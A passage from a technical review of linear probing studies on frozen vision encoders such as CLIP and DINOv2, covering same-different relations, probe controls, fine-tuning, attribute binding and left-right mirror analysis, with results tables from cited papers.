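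This control is less useful when the test objects are new, as in the probe experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues. No probe can learn from the old pairs how to predict a random label for a new one, so any probe's control accuracy would be about 50%. The control would be more useful for comparing encoders. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0 points). They suggest that the first layer may just make the word easier to identify.

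Control accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. A comparison of two encoders should therefore report task accuracy and control accuracy for each.

A colour shortcut would pass the random-label control because comparing colours requires no memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model trained on test questions, therefore requires a second control: the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets. Here, that classifier would use only simple measurements, such as the number of colours, the amount of ink and the mix of edge directions. If it scored 99% on the coloured shapes, the frozen probe's 99.9% could be explained without any comparison of objects.

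### Untrained encoders and encoders without captions

Baseline encoders can show how much of a probe's score depends on CLIP's original training. For an untrained baseline, researchers would freeze a ViT-B/16 with random weights, train the same probe on its embeddings of the same 6,400 images, and repeat this with several sets of random weights.

The closest published results to an untrained baseline come from ViT-B/16 encoders that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on the same-different task from random weights. Training updated all the weights, so the results show how much an encoder can learn from 6,400 images alone.

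| Dataset | Whole encoder trained from random weights (%) | Probe on frozen CLIP embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 51.7 | 81.9 |
| Characters | 54.8 | 94.4 |
| Shapes | 92.9 | 99.9 |
| Photographs | 76.7 | 100 |

The gap is only 7 points on shapes but about 40 on characters and 30 on squiggles. CLIP's original training evidently provided something useful for line drawings that the small training set couldn't. CLIP may have learned to compare the two objects, or it may just have learned good features for strokes and curves, from which a probe can measure variety.

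Comparing CLIP with an encoder trained without captions would test whether the text matters. After fine-tuning on coloured shapes, an ImageNet ViT-B/16 labelled 34% of pairs that matched only in colour as "same", compared with 12% for CLIP. For pairs that matched in colour and outline, the figures were 81% and 41%. The ImageNet encoder therefore relied more on colour, but either CLIP's captions or its much larger set of training images could explain the difference. It would be cleaner to train two encoders of the same design on the same images, one with captions and one without, and probe both while frozen. Researchers could also train an encoder on captions that omit words such as "same" and "two of", which Tartaglini and colleagues suspect teach the relation.

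### Probes that read local colour

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of its probes used shortcuts. The study examined vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, using diagrams of five labelled nodes with arrows between them. One probe had to determine the colour of node A from the features of a single image patch. In pilot experiments, it reached 100% accuracy at some patches by reading only the patch's own colour, without identifying whether the patch belonged to node A. Other probes used similar shortcuts with shape and position.

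Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of training diagrams in which node A was missing, with "not applicable" as the correct answer. A probe that read only the local colour would get all of these wrong. They report that this solved the problem.

For a same-different probe, the equivalent extra class would be images of a single object, labelled "not applicable". An image of one red mug has as many colours as an image of two identical red mugs, so counting colours would no longer be enough. The fix would probably be weaker here, though, because a single object covers about half as much of the image as two, and a linear probe could combine that cue with the colour count to separate all three classes without comparing the objects.

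### Images that differ only in the relation

Matched images block shortcuts more directly. Take two objects, A and B, and two fixed positions, and make four images: A with A, B with B, A with B, and B with A. Each object appears equally often in each position in both classes, so neither object predicts the label. Position doesn't predict it either. A test could count a set as correct only if the probe classifies all four images correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in sixteen. No probe on additive embeddings could ever succeed. (Tests of left and right apply a similar idea by swapping two objects.)

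If A is red and B is blue, a probe could still use colour variety to tell same pairs from different ones. Building A and B from the same parts in different arrangements prevents this. For example, A could be a red square on top of a blue triangle, and B a blue triangle on top of a red square. All four images then contain the same colours and shapes in the same amounts, and only the arrangement distinguishes A from B. If a probe still scored well across many such sets, with new parts in the test, the result would be hard to explain by colour or simple variety. A low score would be less informative, because the encoder might not represent the arrangement of parts even within one object.

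Cutting an object out of a picture can also create a shortcut by leaving traces that a probe could detect. In their student project, *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025) avoided this by redrawing each scene from scratch with exactly one object or relation removed. The same method would suit same-different images, since a program could redraw the scene with only one object changed.

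### Removing the direction that the probe found

Even if a probe detects sameness rather than a shortcut, the model may not use that information. A common test is to remove the probe's direction from the model's vectors and measure how much worse the model performs. If the probe's weight vector w has length 1, this means replacing each vector h with h − (h·w)w, which has no component along w.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing what a probe reads usually fails to remove the information. In small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, a new probe trained after the removal was about as accurate as the original. For example, if h = (y, y) and the probe reads the first coordinate, removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y just as well. A large drop in the model's performance after the removal may therefore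 mean only that the model relied on the first coordinate, and no drop may mean that it used the second.

Jiang recommends removing one direction at a time, training a new probe after each removal, until no linear probe beats chance. Removing many directions can reduce accuracy by itself, so the control is to remove an equal number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probed directions reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random ones reduced it by less than 3%.

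Given a final image embedding u and two caption embeddings, v₁ ("two identical objects") and v₂ ("two different objects"), CLIP favours the first caption if u·v₁ is greater than u·v₂, or equivalently, if u·(v₁ − v₂) is above 0. This comparison is a linear probe with weights v₁ − v₂ and a threshold of 0. Removing a direction at right angles to v₁ − v₂ from u therefore can't change which caption CLIP favours, even if a trained probe can use that direction to distinguish same from different accurately.

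Researchers could remove all the directions a probe can use to detect sameness and check whether this makes CLIP worse at choosing the right caption than removing random directions does. The result would be informative only if CLIP could choose correctly before the removal. Yoshida and colleagues had this problem when they replaced the features of patches where probe accuracy was high with an average vector. At a late layer of the vision encoder, this lowered the model's accuracy on node shapes by 55.7 points more than replacing random patches did. It made almost no difference for the direction of arrows, but the model had scored only 53.9% on that question before the change, where chance was 50%.

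Researchers could also use removal to test for a particular shortcut, such as counting colours. They would remove every direction from which a linear probe can read the number of colours, then train a new same-different probe on what is left. This test needs images in which the number of colours varies independently of whether the objects are the same. The coloured shapes dataset would be unsuitable if each shape has a single colour, because every "same" image would then have one colour and every "different" image two. Removing the number of colours would also remove the same-different information, even from an encoder that compared whole objects.

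## Does success after fine-tuning show that the relation was already there?

Success after fine-tuning doesn't show that the relation was already there, because fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights and can build a comparison that the frozen encoder lacked. The best fine-tuned CLIP encoder transfers almost perfectly between kinds of objects, and researchers have partly traced how similar encoders compare two objects. The same measurements on a frozen encoder would show how much of the comparison existed before fine-tuning, but nobody appears to have published them.

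### How much fine-tuning adds

Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned encoders in nearly the same setup as the frozen probes. They again trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output vector, but they also updated the encoder, over 70 passes through 6,400 images. Since the classifier is linear in both cases, any large gain over the frozen probes should come mostly from changes to the encoder.

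These are the average accuracies, in percent, of ViT-B/16 encoders on the three datasets they did not train on. The CLIP averages are published, and the other two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training dataset | CLIP, frozen, with probe | CLIP, fine-tuned | ImageNet, fine-tuned | Random start, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 53.2 | 97.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
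| Characters | 53.9 | 82.0 | 61.4 | 51.2 |
| Shapes | 63.5 | 68.5 | 66.5 | 58.0 |
| Photographs | 56.9 | 72.6 | 65.9 | 59.2 |

Fine-tuning adds about 45 points when the training images are squiggles but only 5 when they are shapes. The 68.5% for shapes also depends little on CLIP's original training, since a ResNet-50 trained on shapes from random weights averaged 67.8%. The original training makes a large difference only for squiggles and characters, which have no colour or texture to compare.

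After fine-tuning on squiggles, the ImageNet encoder scored 95.4% on new squiggles but averaged only 61.3% on the other datasets. It reached high accuracy on other kinds of objects when it was fine-tuned on at least 25,600 squiggles images, four times the usual number, with at least 1,024 different squiggles. An encoder without CLIP's original training can therefore learn a comparison that transfers, although it needs more examples.

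On every dataset except squiggles, the CLIP ViT-B/16 reached nearly 100% validation accuracy after one pass through the training images, which is only 50 updates, so its original training must have supplied most of what it needed. The frozen probes' scores of 94% or more on the same datasets also suggest this. The model took longer to learn squiggles, where the frozen probe also scored lowest. Fine-tuning therefore had the most left to do on squiggles, the dataset that gave the best transfer. This fits the idea that fine-tuning built something new, but training on squiggles might instead have made the encoder use an existing shape comparison that it did not need when colours were available.

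Fine-tuning on squiggles also rearranged the embeddings. In ViT-B/16, the average cosine similarity between squiggle images fell from 0.940 to 0.283, as expected if the embeddings had moved towards two clusters, one for "same" and one for "different". In ResNet-50, it rose from 0.929 to 0.992, even though that encoder also learned the task. Tartaglini and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference and say it may come from their method.

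### Rendered 3D scenes

The fine-tuned CLIP Vision Transformers scored 80% to 90% on the realistic 3D scenes, which are 1,024 computer-generated images of two separately rotated objects on a table. Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet transferred to these scenes to some extent after training on shapes or photographs, but no ResNet, including CLIP's, transferred reliably. Giving both objects the same rotation improved most scores only slightly.

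These results are good evidence that the fine-tuned CLIP Vision Transformers do more than match pixels, but weaker evidence that the encoders compare whole objects. The scenes use only 16 distinct objects, which form 16 "same" pairs and 16 "different" pairs, with 32 images of each pair. Misclassifying every image of one pair would lower the score by only about 3 points. The objects also vary in shape, texture and colour, so comparing colours alone might be enough to classify many pairs.

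### One run in five

The 97.8% average for squiggles comes from medians, so it does not reflect the one run in five that transferred much worse. For the ResNet-50 fine-tuned on characters, two runs in five transferred much worse. All the runs of each encoder started from the same CLIP weights.

The starting weights therefore don't guarantee that fine-tuning will produce a general comparison. The failed run is easier to explain if fine-tuning builds the comparison, but the encoder could also already contain one that training sometimes fails to use. Five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

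### Exposing a comparison or building one

Fine-tuning might expose a comparison that the frozen encoder already makes. In that case, some middle layer would encode that two objects match, but the signal would be weak or mixed with other information in the final embedding. Fine-tuning would then only have to preserve the signal through the later layers. Alternatively, the frozen encoder might only describe each object well, and fine-tuning would teach it to compare those descriptions.

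Researchers could help distinguish these interpretations by training a linear probe on squiggles for each layer of the frozen encoder, using the average of that layer's patch features, and measuring each probe's AUC on photographs.

| Measurement on the frozen encoder | If fine-tuning exposes a comparison | If fine-tuning builds one |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, from one object's patches | Readable | Readable |
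| Sameness on a new kind of object, middle layers | AUC well above 0.5 | AUC near 0.5 |
| Sameness on a new kind of object, final embedding | Weaker than in the middle layers | AUC near 0.5 |
| Sameness, from a small nonlinear network given both objects' features | Readable | Readable |

We would expect to find good object features whether the relation was there before fine-tuning or the model learned it during fine-tuning, so finding them wouldn't settle the question. The transfer test in the middle layers would be the most informative. A high score on new squiggles alone could come from a shortcut.

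In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a language model, Llama-7B. The model was given sentences that placed objects in seven boxes, then completed a sentence about what one box contained. The original model was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. In the original model, 72 attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) were enough to reproduce its accuracy. Using only those heads, the arithmetic versions were right 72% to 73% of the time, so most of the mechanism had survived fine-tuning. But a direct search of those versions found 175 relevant heads, which suggests that fine-tuning had also added to it.

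The equivalent test for CLIP would be to find the heads that compare objects in a fine-tuned encoder and check whether the same heads already do so in the frozen one. The language-model result doesn't make it likely that they do. Llama-7B could already do its task fairly well before fine-tuning, whereas the probe trained on frozen embeddings of squiggles barely beat chance on other kinds of objects.

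Training can also add a feature that a network lacked. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning a simple network can do this while keeping the useful features it already had. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, small networks with no pretraining mostly stayed at chance after ordinary training on ten kinds of objects. After meta-learning on the same images, the six-layer network was almost perfect on new images of all ten kinds. The training method can therefore determine whether a network learns to compare objects at all.

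Fine-tuning on a relational task can also improve object features without putting the relation into them. *RelateAnything* (2026) describes a DINOv3 encoder fine-tuned to predict relations between objects in photographs. The encoder's patch features for objects of the same class became more alike at every depth, but the features of related objects didn't move closer together. The paper attributes the changes to training of the separate network that reads the features of object pairs, rather than to a relational representation forming in the features. By contrast, the encoders that Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned have only a linear classifier on top, so the comparison has to happen inside the encoder.

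Failure after fine-tuning would also be ambiguous. *NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on one line. It reports that fine-tuning alone didn't give language models the ability to answer them, although a linear probe on a frozen vision encoder solved the tasks almost perfectly.

### Describing objects, then comparing them

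Lepori and colleagues first measured where each object's patches attended in encoders they had fine-tuned on coloured shapes. In the CLIP ViT-B/16, whose 12 layers they numbered from 0 to 11, attention within each object peaked at layer 3 and attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6. After that, the objects' patches attended almost entirely to the background, where the encoder may store intermediate results.

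Lepori and colleagues then tested what the early layers encode. They searched the patch features for one set of directions that contained an object's colour and another that contained its shape. For example, the encoder classifies an image of a red star and a blue star as "different". Replacing the colour part of the blue star's features with that of a red object from another image should change the output to "same". These swaps worked in the early layers, for colour and shape separately, but did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards. Swaps that used the wrong object from the other image failed, as expected if each object has its own colour and shape codes.

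In another test, both objects were given the same artificial colour or shape code, to see whether the encoder could compare codes it had never encountered. It did this well when the new code was the sum of two real codes, less well when it was their average, and not at all when it was random. The comparison therefore generalises beyond a memorised list of objects, but only partly.

CLIP's original training clearly helps an encoder learn the task and develop the two stages. An encoder trained on the task from random weights had no clear division into stages and scored 80.5% on new images, while the CLIP encoder scored 99.3%. But suitable training can also produce the stages in an encoder that starts from random weights. In a harder version of the task, with only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour in the training set, such an encoder scored 76.5%. Rewarding attention within objects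 in some layers, and between objects in later ones, raised this to 93.9%. The two stages in a fine-tuned CLIP encoder therefore don't prove that the frozen encoder already had both.

### Changing the judgement

The strongest evidence for an internal "same" signal comes from a task in which each image contains two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. If one pair is two red stars and the other is a green circle and a blue square, the answer is "different". To solve it, an encoder has to determine whether each pair matches and then compare the two results.

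Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of the fine-tuned CLIP encoder to predict, from a pair's patch features, whether its two objects matched. Accuracy peaked at about layer 5 and stayed high in all later layers. They then used the probe to change the encoder's judgement. For a matching pair, they added the probe's direction for "different" to the patch features and let the remaining layers run as usual.

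At layer 5, this intervention reliably changed the encoder's final answer to the correct one for a non-matching pair. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect, so the change wasn't due to disturbance alone. In deeper layers, the probe could still detect whether the pair matched, but adding its direction usually didn't change the answer.

This is stronger evidence than a probe score, which shows only that the information is present. The intervention shows that later layers use that direction to produce the answer, and that the same direction works for pairs with many different colours and shapes. The distinction matters in the deeper layers, where probe accuracy was just as high but changing the direction had little effect. The encoder may have already copied the result to other patches by then, so changing the objects' patches came too late.

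The experiment doesn't show whether frozen embeddings encode the relation, because this encoder had been fine-tuned for 200 epochs on exactly this judgement. The probe also took the patches of a known pair as input, whereas a probe on an embedding gets one vector for the whole image. Lepori and colleagues report no such probe on the encoder before fine-tuning.

A version of this intervention would also be possible on a frozen encoder. The encoder doesn't output a same-different answer, but a probe on its final embedding could provide one. Researchers could then add the "different" direction at a middle layer and check whether the probe's output changes.

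### Frozen layers and larger models since 2025

The closest layer-by-layer measurements on frozen encoders test whether two patches belong to one object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* reports that probes on a large CLIP encoder were most accurate about two-thirds of the way through, at 82.9%, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Probes reached 84.2% on an encoder trained on ImageNet labels and 90.2% on the large DINOv2 encoder. Frozen middle layers therefore contain information about how two patches relate, whether or not the encoder was trained on captions, but the probes had to multiply the two patches' features together to read it well.

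This signal partly reflects whether two objects are alike. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* reports that probes on DINOv2 and DINOv3 were 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. For a simple threshold on feature similarity, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. Confusing two objects because they are alike is an error when the task is to tell them apart, but a same-different comparison could use that likeness. Nobody appears to have tested whether fine-tuning on the same-different task strengthens this signal.

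In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models without fine-tuning them on the task. Each model saw two example images with a shared pattern, such as small-large-small, and chose between a new image with the same pattern and one that reused the original objects. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose the pattern every time and GPT-5.4-mini only 32% of the time. In open models, the early layers grouped the images by their objects and the late layers by their pattern. Changing the activity of particular attention heads shifted the models' choices.

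The order resembles the one Lepori and colleagues found, and here it arose without training on this task. But a vision-language model has many more layers after the image encoder in which to compare images, so its success doesn't show that the relation was present in the encoder's output, let alone in a single embedding.

### Did captions teach CLIP the relation?

Tartaglini and colleagues hypothesize that CLIP learned the relation from words such as "same" and "two of" in captions, but they also suggest the number of training images and their diversity as alternative explanations. The results from frozen embeddings can't distinguish between these three explanations unless researchers also probe an encoder trained without captions.

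Captions that express number are uncommon but not negligible. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION-2B, a large public collection of web images and captions, and found counting words in 8.8% of captions. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only 1.7% of all captions described the number of things in the image. If CLIP's 400 million captions were similar, about 7 million of them would describe number.

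The study didn't count the word "same", so we don't know from it how often captions state the relation directly. The caption "two dogs" fits any two dogs, even ones that look quite different. Kamath and colleagues found that contrastive models were poor at skills that captions seldom describe, including counting, even when the models and datasets were larger. CLIP may have learned something about pairs from captions, but it would be surprising if it had learned exact visual matching from them.

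The fine-tuned encoders that Lepori and colleagues compared allow a more direct test. These are their percentage accuracies on new coloured shapes, the task with two pairs, and 3D scenes like those of Tartaglini and colleagues. For the 3D scenes, the encoders had trained only on coloured shapes.

| Original training | Images (millions) | New coloured shapes | Two pairs | 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
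| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 50.9 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| None | 0 | 80.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

DINOv2 was trained on images without captions, yet it matched CLIP on both tasks with flat shapes. Its early layers also had separate codes for colour and shape, and adding the probe's direction changed its judgements of pairs. An encoder can therefore acquire this mechanism through fine-tuning without having been trained on captions. Adding the direction worked much less well on the ImageNet, DINO and MAE encoders, although they scored 88% to 93% on the two-pair task, so high accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't imply the same mechanism.

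Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of original training data matters more than the training objective. CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on far more images than the other encoders, had the clearest stages. But this is only a correlation across five encoders, which also differ in their training objectives.

Only the 3D scenes favour CLIP over DINOv2, by 46 points. Captions could be the reason, since the same words describe a mug from any angle and might teach the encoder to ignore rotation and lighting. But captions alone were not sufficient, because CLIP's ResNet-50 learned from the same captions as its Vision Transformer and failed on the 3D scenes. CLIP and DINOv2 also differ in their training images and patch size. A misplaced threshold could also explain DINOv2's 48.0%, since the published result is an accuracy without an AUC, and the encoder's attention still moved from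 within objects to between them in these scenes.

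## What do frozen embeddings hold about other relations between objects?

Frozen embeddings encode a good deal about some other relations between objects, but caption matching and linear probes can't always recover it. A linear probe on a single CLIP embedding can usually identify which of two objects is red and, in simple photographs, whether one object is to the left or right of another. CLIP does little better than chance on either task when it compares images with captions. An encoder's patch features contain more information than its pooled embedding, including much of the information about which patches belong to the same object.

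These results don't apply directly to sameness. A cube's colour is a property of one object, and two patches can belong to the same mug without looking alike. Left and right depend on where the objects are, not on whether they match.

### Which colour belongs to which object

An image of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as an image of a blue cube and a red sphere. To tell the two images apart, an encoder has to represent which colour goes with which shape. This ability is called attribute binding, and a model that represents only the list of colours and shapes is called a bag-of-words model.

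Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested frozen CLIP encoders on computer-generated scenes with two objects. The simplest scenes show two different solids (a cube, a sphere or a cylinder), each in one of eight colours. For each solid, they trained a linear probe to predict its colour from the embedding of the whole image. The average accuracy was 96% for the large ViT-L/14 and 90% for ViT-B/16, the encoder used in the same-different experiment. On more realistic scenes with two coloured animals, the accuracies were 95% and 92%, respectively.

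A probe that could detect only which colours were present would be right whenever both solids had the same colour, which happens one time in eight, and half the time otherwise. Its accuracy would be 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2, or about 56%, which is a better baseline than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight colours. Koishigarina and colleagues also measured a practical baseline by training encoders from random weights to identify the colours in an image but not the objects they belonged to. Probes on those encoders' embeddings scored 66%, possibly because the encoders kept some information about which colour went with which object, even though their task didn't require it. The test was fairly small, with only about 13 combinations of coloured solids for each probe, but 96% is well above both baselines.

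CLIP itself was much worse at choosing between a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. ViT-L/14 chose correctly for 58% of the solids and 50% of the animals in the test scenes. Koishigarina and colleagues trained one matrix A to transform the caption embeddings, which changes the similarity between image embedding u and caption embedding v from u·v to u·(Av). With both encoders frozen, accuracy rose to 95% for solids and 94% for animals. The image embeddings therefore contained the pairing of colours with objects, but the caption embeddings encoded it along different directions.

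### Why colour probes don't need a comparison

An additive embedding limits a same-different probe to 75% accuracy, but it need not limit a colour probe. Suppose an image's embedding is c + u(red cube) + u(blue sphere). To detect the red cube, a linear probe needs a direction along which the red cube's vector contributes 1 and every other object's vector contributes 0. The sphere then has no effect on the probe's output, whereas a same-different judgement depends on both objects.

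Uselis and colleagues found that the colour probes work roughly this way. When they replaced each CLIP embedding with the sum of its objects' estimated vectors, probe accuracy was still 96% on the solids and 98% on the animals. When they instead subtracted the two object vectors from each embedding and trained new probes on what was left, accuracy at recognising the objects fell from 96% to 1%. After they subtracted only the separate vectors for colours and shapes, accuracy was still 85%, so an object's vector contains more than a "red" part plus a "cube" part. A high colour score is therefore good evidence that CLIP encodes each object, but not that it encodes a comparison between them.

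Part of the probes' accuracy may not depend on training the encoder. In the same study, probes on an untrained image encoder recognised the objects with 71% accuracy. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain that this can happen because a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, the input depended on two hidden numbers, and about 100 random features were enough for a linear probe to recover both almost perfectly. They also tested a much wider network trained to recover those numbers, with a strong penalty on large weights. Probes were nearly perfect on both this network and an untrained one, although the hidden numbers explained 99% of the variation in the trained network's features and only about 20% in the untrained network's.

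An untrained encoder isn't enough for every binding task. Koishigarina and colleagues also tested whether a linear probe could detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. With CLIP embeddings, the probe's accuracy stayed above 80% for up to 35 objects, while with an untrained encoder it was at chance. This task still tests for one particular object, so it doesn't require comparing two objects either.

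### Combinations that the encoder has to handle without examples

The colour probes were tested on new scenes, but the coloured objects in those scenes were not new. A red cube in a test scene, for example, might have appeared in training beside a different object. Uselis and colleagues asked whether they could predict how CLIP represents a red cube from how it represents other red things and other cubes. They trained small neural networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, leaving some coloured objects out of the training scenes entirely. They then took probes trained on real embeddings and applied them to the predicted embeddings of scenes made only from the left-out objects.

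For image encoders, accuracy at recognising whole objects never exceeded 20%, while accuracy on individual colours and shapes was above 80% once the training set covered more than 30% of the objects. The low accuracy on whole objects reflects a failure to predict the embeddings, not a failure of linear probes on new combinations. CLIP's vector for a red cube evidently doesn't follow a simple rule that works for all colours and shapes. Uselis and colleagues suggest that this makes it hard for the image and text encoders to agree on unfamiliar combinations.

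The limitation doesn't seem to be inherent in this type of model. In the same study, small image-text-style models trained from scratch on made-up scenes learned to recognise unseen objects when their training covered enough of the possible objects. A formula that both added and multiplied the property vectors predicted these models' embeddings well, but it failed to predict object information in CLIP's embeddings.

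An irregular code for objects would matter less for sameness. Whatever vector CLIP gives an unfamiliar object, it should give a second copy nearly the same one, apart from the effect of position. The encoder would have to compare two vectors it had never encountered, rather than predict them from a rule. No colour probe tests that ability.

### Linear and quadratic probes

When Koishigarina and colleagues added more solids to their scenes, accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Huang and colleagues used even more crowded images, each with 18 flat shapes chosen from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. The probes' task was to identify which of the 64 combinations were present, using features from a frozen DINOv2-Large encoder.

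Without the embedding, there are 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which objects an image contains. The average loss of a trained probe estimates how many bits remain once the embedding is known. The linear probe left 34.2 bits, so it recovered (39.9 − 34.2)/39.9, or 14.3%, of the information. The researchers also calculated how much each probe recovered beyond what the list of colours and shapes alone would reveal.

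| Features | Probe | Object information recovered (%) | Recovered beyond the list of colours and shapes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Linear | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Class token | Quadratic | 44.9 | 37.9 |
| Class token | Deep network | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| All patch features | Attention, then quadratic | 92.2 | 94.1 |

The linear probe recovered almost nothing about pairing in these images. The quadratic probe recovered most of what the deep network did, although the network had about 46 times as many parameters. Most of the pairing information in this summary vector therefore seems to lie in products of coordinates, which a linear probe can't compute.

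The patch features contain far more than the class token, but pooling may not explain the whole gap. The probe for patch features could pick out the patches relevant to each object, which a probe on a single vector can't do. The deep network's score is only a lower limit on what the class token contains, though Huang and colleagues treat it as a good estimate.

This doesn't contradict the 96% on two solids, since the encoder, the number of objects and the question all differ. The encoder probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because on a similar set with seven colours and seven shapes, CLIP's ViT-L/14 retained slightly more pairing information than DINOv2-Large (47.7% against 41.8%). A same-different image has only two objects, so the difficulty there is comparing them, not crowding.

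### Whether two patches belong to one object

The difference between linear and quadratic probes is even more important when a probe receives two patches and has to decide whether they belong to one object. For patch features x and y, *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* compares two main kinds of score:

- linear: w·x + w·y + b
- quadratic: xᵀWy + b, where W is a matrix of weights

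The linear score just adds one number for each patch, so it has the same kind of limit as a same-different probe on additive embeddings. So its low accuracy isn't evidence that the encoder lacks the information. The quadratic score doesn't have this limit, because it multiplies the two sets of features, as attention does.

Quadratic probes were more accurate from the middle layers onwards. Only DINOv2-Large exceeded 90% accuracy. The signal was weaker in CLIP and weakest in MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, where accuracy reached 76.3%. Shuffling the part of DINOv2-Large's features that the probe relied on made the features less useful for outlining objects, so the signal wasn't just a by-product of the probe.

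Patches can look alike without belonging to the same object. The same paper illustrates this with an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe mostly separated the individual cars. In later layers, it increasingly treated patches from all the red cars as parts of the same object.

A same-different comparison could use this merging, but the merging also included the car of another make, so the likeness was closer to "both are red cars" than to an exact match. A probe that relied on it might accept two different photographs of similar cars as the same.

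Position information lets an encoder represent identical objects separately. The paper proves that if two patches have the same contents and the same position code, attention gives them the same output. In DINOv2-Large, probes recovered a patch's position less accurately near the end of the network, where the cars' representations merged.

### How the signal changes with distance

*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* reports that the same-object signal weakens as two patches of an object get farther apart. It describes the chance that a probe says "same object" at a distance of d patches by

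P(d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

where a is the size of the part that fades with distance, λ is how quickly it fades, and c is the level that remains. For a large CLIP encoder on everyday photographs, λ was about 7.6 patches and c about 0.42. The fading part therefore drops to about 37% of its starting value after 7.6 patches. The probe's overall AUC was 0.85.

The pattern appeared with all three kinds of probe in the study, although the exact value of λ depended on the analysis. One probe is called linear, but it is a restricted quadratic probe because its input is the elementwise product of the two patches' features. Its success therefore doesn't conflict with the failure of truly linear probes.

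Some weakening with distance is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The study attributes the level that remains mostly to object class. Neither the weakening nor the remaining level measures whether two separate objects match, but the effect of distance would be worth checking in the same-different task too. On ViT-B/16's grid of 14 by 14 patches, the two objects in the images of Tartaglini and colleagues are each at most four patches wide, and their centres can be up to about 14 patches apart. If the encoder compares nearby objects better than distant ones, a frozen probe should make more errors as that distance grows.

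### Splitting an embedding with a mirror

The studies of left and right come closest to testing where relational information gets lost. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten frozen contrastive encoders, including the original CLIP ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. They started with 206 clean photographs, two for each of 103 pairs of objects, with the objects' left-right order reversed between the two.

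A mirror image swaps left and right but keeps most other things the same. If z(I) is the embedding of an image I and z(FI) is the embedding of its mirror image, one can split z(I) into two parts:

z⁺(I) = ½ [z(I) + z(FI)]

z⁻(I) = ½ [z(I) − z(FI)]

Adding the two parts gives back z(I). The first is the same for an image and its mirror image, while the second changes sign. For example, if z(I) = (0.6, 0.3) and z(FI) = (0.6, 0.1), then z⁺ = (0.6, 0.2) and z⁻ = (0, 0.1). For any probe weights w,

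w·z(I) − w·z(FI) = 2 w·z⁻(I)

so a linear probe that gives an image and its mirror image different scores must do so through z⁻.

Probes on z⁻ distinguished left from right with 77% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. Probes on the whole embedding scored 65% to 94%. Removing z⁺ improved accuracy for every encoder, by a median of 14 points. The whole embedding contains the same information, but with only about 200 photographs, a probe can easily pick up differences between objects that are unrelated to left and right.

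The two original CLIP encoders rank in opposite orders on left-right position and on sameness. On left and right, ResNet-50 beat ViT-B/16 by about 14 points with both versions of the probe (82% against 67% on the whole embedding, and 91% against 77% on z⁻). In the same-different experiment, ViT-B/16 was 14 to 22 points ahead on new objects of the same kind, so we can't call either encoder better at relations in general. ResNet-50 may do better on left and right because convolutional networks keep position more directly, but neither study tested this.

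For sameness, the useful part should be z⁺, since two matching objects still match in a mirror. A probe on z⁻ alone could not exceed 75% accuracy on a balanced same-different test that included every image's mirror image. An image and its mirror image get opposite values of w·z⁻, so the probe can't label both "different" if its bias b is positive, or both "same" if b is zero or negative. It therefore mislabels at least half of the images in one class. Training a same-different probe on z⁺ would remove some irrelevant variation and require only that each image's mirror image be embedded too.

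### Information that captions don't reach

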